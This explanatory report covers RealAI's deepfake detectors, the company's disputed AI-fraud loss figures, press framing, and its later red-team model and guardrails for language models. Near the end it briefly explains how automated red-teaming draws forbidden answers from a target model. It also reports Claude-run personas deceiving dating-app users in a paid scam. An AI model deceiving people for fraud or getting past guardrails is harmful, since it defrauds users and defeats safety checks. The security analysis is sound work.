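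By 2026 some of WAIC's *anquan* programme covered risks very different from face-swapping. Sina Technology (2026) reports in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* that a forum on frontier AI and agents on 19 July brought together more than 20 experts and decision-makers and released five pieces of work. The forum's themes included monitoring the risks of the most advanced models and planning for emergencies in which AI agents escape control. The article does not name RealAI among the participants.

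The page *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Tian as a participant in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign experts. It gives his position at RealAI but not what he argued at the meetings.

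## Warnings of deepfake fraud and how the press framed them

RealAI sold DeepReal to institutions. In June 2024 it launched RealBelieve, a program for the public that is meant to warn people during a video call when the face on the screen may be fake. The company promoted the launch with figures on fraud losses, which are more open to question than the product.

### A detector for home users

Xiao Zihao, the co-founder, told Sixth Tone that the change of direction followed the February 2024 launch of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which he expected to bring a surge of new threats. Development took three months, and most of the work went into shrinking RealAI's existing detectors until they could run in real time on an ordinary computer.

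Sora is an odd reason for a tool that checks video calls, because it made clips from written descriptions and did not change a caller's face live. It could still help a fraudster who prepares a video beforehand. Xiao had described this method a year earlier in Xinmin Weekly, a Shanghai news magazine, explaining that the caller plays a finished face-swap video into the chat.

RealBelieve came as a desktop program and a browser plugin. It scanned text, pictures and video while the user read a web page or talked on Zoom, and raised an alert if it found AI-made content. Users could also upload files, including sound recordings, according to Sun.

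RealAI said the tool could flag content that was "over 90% AI-generated" within milliseconds. This could mean that AI made at least 90% of the content, in which case a fraudster could stay below the threshold by mixing real and fake material, which Xiao named as the company's biggest difficulty. It could also mean that the software raises an alert once it is 90% confident, which would reveal little about how often it is right. Xiao said the smaller model performed as well as the original, but Sixth Tone gives no figures for either. False alerts would also be a bigger problem for home users than for a bank under attack. Most people get so few fake calls that nearly all alerts would be false, and users may learn to dismiss them.

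Some frauds don't involve a browser, so they would never reach a detector of this kind. *杀猪盘用上了AI，骗局开始批量生产* (高, 2026), an article on the business site Huxiu, recounts one such case, which China's Supreme People's Court made public in February 2026. An accomplice visited elderly people at home and dialled a number, and a cloned voice on the line posed as their grandson. Three victims lost 60,000 yuan in all.

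高 also describes a report by the American AI company Anthropic on a Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas run by Anthropic's model Claude chatted with at least 25,000 users, who had to buy tokens to continue. Part-time workers handled the video calls, so a face detector would have correctly reported a real person. A text detector working inside the apps might have caught the chats.

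Yang Ke, a criminal lawyer whom Gao interviewed, suggests cheaper checks, such as asking a suspicious caller to touch an ear, turn their head or answer a question about a shared past. Better face-swap software may pass the first two checks, but the third doesn't depend on picture quality.

RealAI opened the beta test on 21 June 2024 without setting a date for public release, and it is unconfirmed whether a full release followed. Two Beijing Youth Daily items on the company in 2026 do not mention the product. By then, home users could also upload suspicious video, voice recordings or pictures to an AI check that the police had added to the National Anti-Fraud Centre app. 张 (2026) reports this in *如何应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪？公安部回应*, an article for the Beijing News, but gives no accuracy figure. Uploading a file is slower than getting a live alert and does not help during a call, but a start-up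 would struggle to reach as many people as a police app.

### The claim to be first

Sun calls RealBelieve the world's first product to detect AI-made content in real time. According to Sixth Tone, the company made the narrower claim that RealBelieve would be the first such tool released in China.

The wider claim doesn't hold as worded, because Intel announced its FakeCatcher system in November 2022, about 19 months earlier. Intel calls FakeCatcher the first real-time deepfake detection platform on a promotional page, *以高达 96% 以上的准确率检测 AI 生成的深度伪造*, and puts its accuracy above 96%. The system runs on servers and can check up to 72 video streams at once. RealBelieve instead ran on a user's own computer and covered text as well as faces, so RealAI might have been justified in calling it the first consumer tool of its kind.

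Even within China, the claim depends on what "real-time" means. DeepReal's advertised speed of 30 milliseconds per frame was already fast enough for ordinary video in 2021, but continuous scanning on a home computer without an upload was new. Xiao Yanghua, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Sixth Tone that this was a step forward because older tools could take up to a minute. The article does not mention Xiao testing the software.

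### The elevenfold rise in losses

RealAI told Sixth Tone that AI fraud had caused losses of 16.7 million yuan in 2023 and that the 2024 figure had already reached 185.7 million by June. That is an elevenfold increase in half the time:

185.7 / 16.7 ≈ 11.1

Sixth Tone converts the first sum to $2.3 million, which implies about 7.26 yuan to the dollar. At that rate the second sum is

185.7 million / 7.26 ≈ $25.6 million

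In early 2024 news broke of a single fraud of almost exactly this size. An employee of a Hong Kong company joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and paid out HK$200 million, as Sun recounts. The fraudsters had built the officer's face and voice from public material. The Hong Kong dollar is held close to 7.8 to the US dollar, so the loss was

200 million / 7.8 ≈ $25.6 million

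The most likely explanation for the match is that this one case makes up most or all of RealAI's 2024 figure, though it could be a coincidence, and both conversions involve rounding. This is an inference, because Sixth Tone names only RealAI as the source and no published count behind the figures has been found.

If the inference is right, the Hong Kong fraud accounts for most of the rise. Sixth Tone puts that loss at more than $25 million, or at least 181.5 million yuan at the same exchange rate. That would leave about 4 million yuan for all other cases combined in nearly six months, a slower pace than in 2023. The Hong Kong fraud is therefore poor evidence that scams against ordinary consumers had multiplied, but it is still a fair argument for RealBelieve, which best suits an office worker on a conference call at a desk.

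The 2023 figure also looks more like a sum of known cases than a national estimate. China Daily (2023) reported that a company representative surnamed Guo transferred 4.3 million yuan after a video chat with someone posing as a friend. That is about a quarter of RealAI's total for the year, so a single case can change the total a lot. The bank helped police in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, stop 3.37 million yuan of the transfer, but about 930,000 yuan was still missing. RealAI's figure could include either the full transfer or only the missing amount.

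### What the police have counted

Official figures exist, but they cover different things.

| Date | Police figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Fewer than 10 cases | Fraud with swapped faces or voices, nationwide |
| August 2023 | 79 cases solved, 515 suspects arrested | Cases linked to deepfakes in a police campaign |
| July 2026 | More than 170 cases in half a year | Rumours made with AI, not fraud |
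| September 2026 | More than 300 cases solved, over 500 million yuan | Face-swap fraud, period not stated |

*视频确认了 钱还是被骗了* (2023), an article based on material from Xinhua and the industry ministry, reported that police said talk of a nationwide outbreak of AI fraud was untrue, though they considered the trend worth watching. An officer on the Ministry of Public Security's panel of experts said such scams were still rare because each attempt was expensive. The fraudster needed many pictures and voice samples of the person to be imitated, control of that person's WeChat account, and enough knowledge of the victim to play the part.

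Two months later, SHINE's *Chinese police arrest 515 suspects for deep-fake fraud* gave a much larger number. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the later campaign dealt with the misuse of personal information and may have included people who forged faces for identity checks without calling a victim. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, reports that police in Qingdao broke up one such network, which had made more than 50,000 moving face videos to pass facial recognition and register false accounts. Totals for this kind of fraud therefore depend on whether they count cases or fake videos.

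At a briefing in July 2026, Jiang Guoli, head of the ministry's criminal investigation bureau, listed impersonation fraud among the main forms of AI crime. The Science and Technology Daily article *公安部：多措并举应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪* (何, 2026) reports Jiang's count of AI rumour cases but no total for AI fraud.

The September figure is the most useful for comparison but the least well documented. 高 takes it from the newspaper Economic Observer, which attributes it to the ministry. 法源观察 (2026), a commentary account, repeats it in *普通人被AI诈骗的可能性*, but the ministry's own notice has not been found. The average is roughly 1.7 million yuan per case, and the largest case involved 20 million.

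If those numbers are right, they support the inference about Hong Kong. The largest mainland case was about a ninth the size of the Hong Kong loss. Without Hong Kong, RealAI's total of 185.7 million yuan in under six months would have required at least ten cases of the largest size or about 110 average ones. This is not proof, because the police figure covers only solved cases and would leave out a large unsolved one.

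Face-swap cases are a small share of phone and internet fraud in China. Police solved 258,000 phone and internet fraud cases in 2025, according to *Nation ups ante against telecom fraud* (Yang, 2026). Even if all 300 or so face-swap cases had fallen within one year, there would be only about one for every 860 solved. In June 2026 a senior police official said that total fraud cases had fallen year on year for eight months in a row, according to *Telecom, online fraud cases continue to fall, but vigilance urged* (Yang, 2026). The most common type was the fake-order rebate scam, according to *公安部：我国电诈案件发案已连续 8 个月同比下降，刷单返利诈骗占比最高* (IT之家, 2026). This scam doesn't require a forged face, since victims earn small commissions for placing sham online orders and then pay in larger sums that they never get back.

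The police probably miss some deepfake fraud. Liu Zongxin, a lawyer who handles economic crime, told 高 that many victims of AI-assisted scams stay silent out of shame or because they had traded in cryptocurrency, which Chinese law does not protect. Even when victims report a case, the police may not record it as deepfake fraud. *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) explains that Singapore's police do not track reports of deepfakes impersonating public figures, businesses or government agencies, because telling whether AI made something usually takes detailed forensic work. Chinese investigators face the same difficulty.

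The increase from fewer than ten cases to more than 300 suggests that RealAI was right that deepfake fraud was growing, although the two counts may use different definitions and the later one may cover several years. RealAI's own loss figures are weak evidence for that growth.

### Five ways of telling the story

Journalists have presented RealAI's work in quite different ways. The five examples below are not a representative sample, so they can't show how Chinese media in general cover AI security.

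| Outlet and year | Owner | Frame | Source of figures about RealAI or fraud | Outside voice | Failure or limit mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Daily, 2021 | Science ministry | National security and a product launch | "Data", probably RealAI's | None | Forgers adapt; no DeepReal failure |
| Xinmin Weekly, 2023 | State-owned Shanghai United Media Group | AI against AI | RealAI for accuracy; news reports for fraud | Yan Xiaoling, on training AI models | Older methods are losing their effect |
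| TMTPost, 2024 (Sun) | Private technology-media company | Superintelligence and urgency | RealAI for clients; no source given for the Hong Kong loss | Several, none on the product | None for RealBelieve |
| Sixth Tone, 2024 | State-owned Shanghai United Media Group | Consumer protection | RealAI | Xiao Yanghua, on the product and its limits | Mixed content is hard to detect |
| Beijing Youth Daily, 2026 | State-owned paper founded by Beijing's Communist Youth League | Young founders as gatekeepers, then guardrails | No performance figures | None | None |

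The 2021 launch report set DeepReal beside threats to courts and national security, which suited a newspaper that officials read.

Two years later, the subject was financial fraud. In June 2023, days after the article with the police denial appeared, Xinmin Weekly said in a section heading that AI fraud was breaking out across the country. It also repeated a rumour that such scams succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Nobody could have measured that rate, because doing so requires a count of attempts, and people who hang up on a fraudster rarely report the call.

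Xiao Zihao's remedy was to use AI to beat AI. The methods he described included training a detector on forged material and checking for inconsistencies between frames, traces of editing around a face, and unnatural behaviour, such as not blinking for a long time. RealAI's platform combines such signs to estimate how likely it is that the material is forged, and the response depends on that estimate.

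Xiao said these methods reached 99.9% accuracy on public datasets. He gave no figure for real-world use, saying only that RealAI's accuracy was among the best in the industry. Customers need that figure because high scores on familiar data often don't carry over to new fakes. Xin and Wang (2026), in *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?*, write that some of the signs he described, such as unnatural edges and mismatched frames, are rapidly disappearing as models improve. They favour labelling content when it is created and having platforms check it.

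Sun's TMTPost article linked the same kind of product to concerns about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Two days before the RealBelieve launch, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had announced a company devoted to safe superintelligence. Tian Tian commented on Sutskever's break with OpenAI and argued that safety work was extremely urgent. The article also quotes two leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on catastrophic risk. None of them discusses whether RealBelieve works. Tian also argued, more practically, that businesses won't trust large models with serious tasks until someone makes them safe and controllable. That argument explains the market RealAI hoped for better than the talk of superintelligence does.

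Sixth Tone asked sceptically in its headline whether a browser plugin could solve AI fraud. Professor Xiao Yanghua thought detection tools could reduce the problem, but that a fundamental solution would need regulation. The article was the only one of the five to include an outside judgement on the product, but it also repeated the claim of an elevenfold rise in losses without checking it or citing an independent source on crime.

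Ownership doesn't explain the differences. Sixth Tone belongs to a state-owned group and raised more doubts than the privately owned TMTPost, while its sister publication Xinmin Weekly did not question RealAI's accuracy claim. Format may matter more, because a launch story usually has to appear within days, before outsiders have had time to test the product.

### From fake faces to language models

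In July 2026 the Beijing Youth Daily included RealAI in a video series about young entrepreneurs. The feature credits the company with seven years of building a line of defence. Tian, the only person quoted, called protecting face recognition just one practical use of the company's products. He said more secure and controllable AI could help people with more complex decisions.

Two weeks later, the paper's profile of RealAI covered only its red-team model and guardrails for language models, and did not mention faces. Tian said the company wanted to continue security research as AI moves into robots, and to release new products when the time is right. He was again the only person quoted, and the profile did not name any model that had failed a test.

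A red-team test usually works in rounds. The attacking model writes a request designed to draw out a forbidden answer, the target responds, and a person or another model judges whether the attack succeeded. After many rounds, the tester can report the share of attacks that succeeded. Guardrails can screen the requests, the answers or both.

A buyer of guardrails, like a buyer of a deepfake detector, needs two error rates: the share of attacks that get through and the share of harmless requests that the guardrails refuse. The second is easy to overlook because attack tests don't measure it, and a system that refused everything would pass them all. Testing guardrails only on attacks from the vendor's own red-team model has the same problem as testing a detector only on familiar fakes. The guardrails may do well simply because their makers knew which attacks to expect.

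Buyers should also ask which rules the guardrails enforce. According to the profile, the output will be trustworthy, controllable and in line with regulations, and in China those regulations cover much more than fraud and data leaks. Yan Xiaoling told Xinmin Weekly in 2023 that trainers asked models leading questions about national sovereignty, racial discrimination and separatist views, then corrected the answers to teach the models the boundaries. A high score for "safe" output could therefore reflect protection against data theft, compliance with political content rules, or both.
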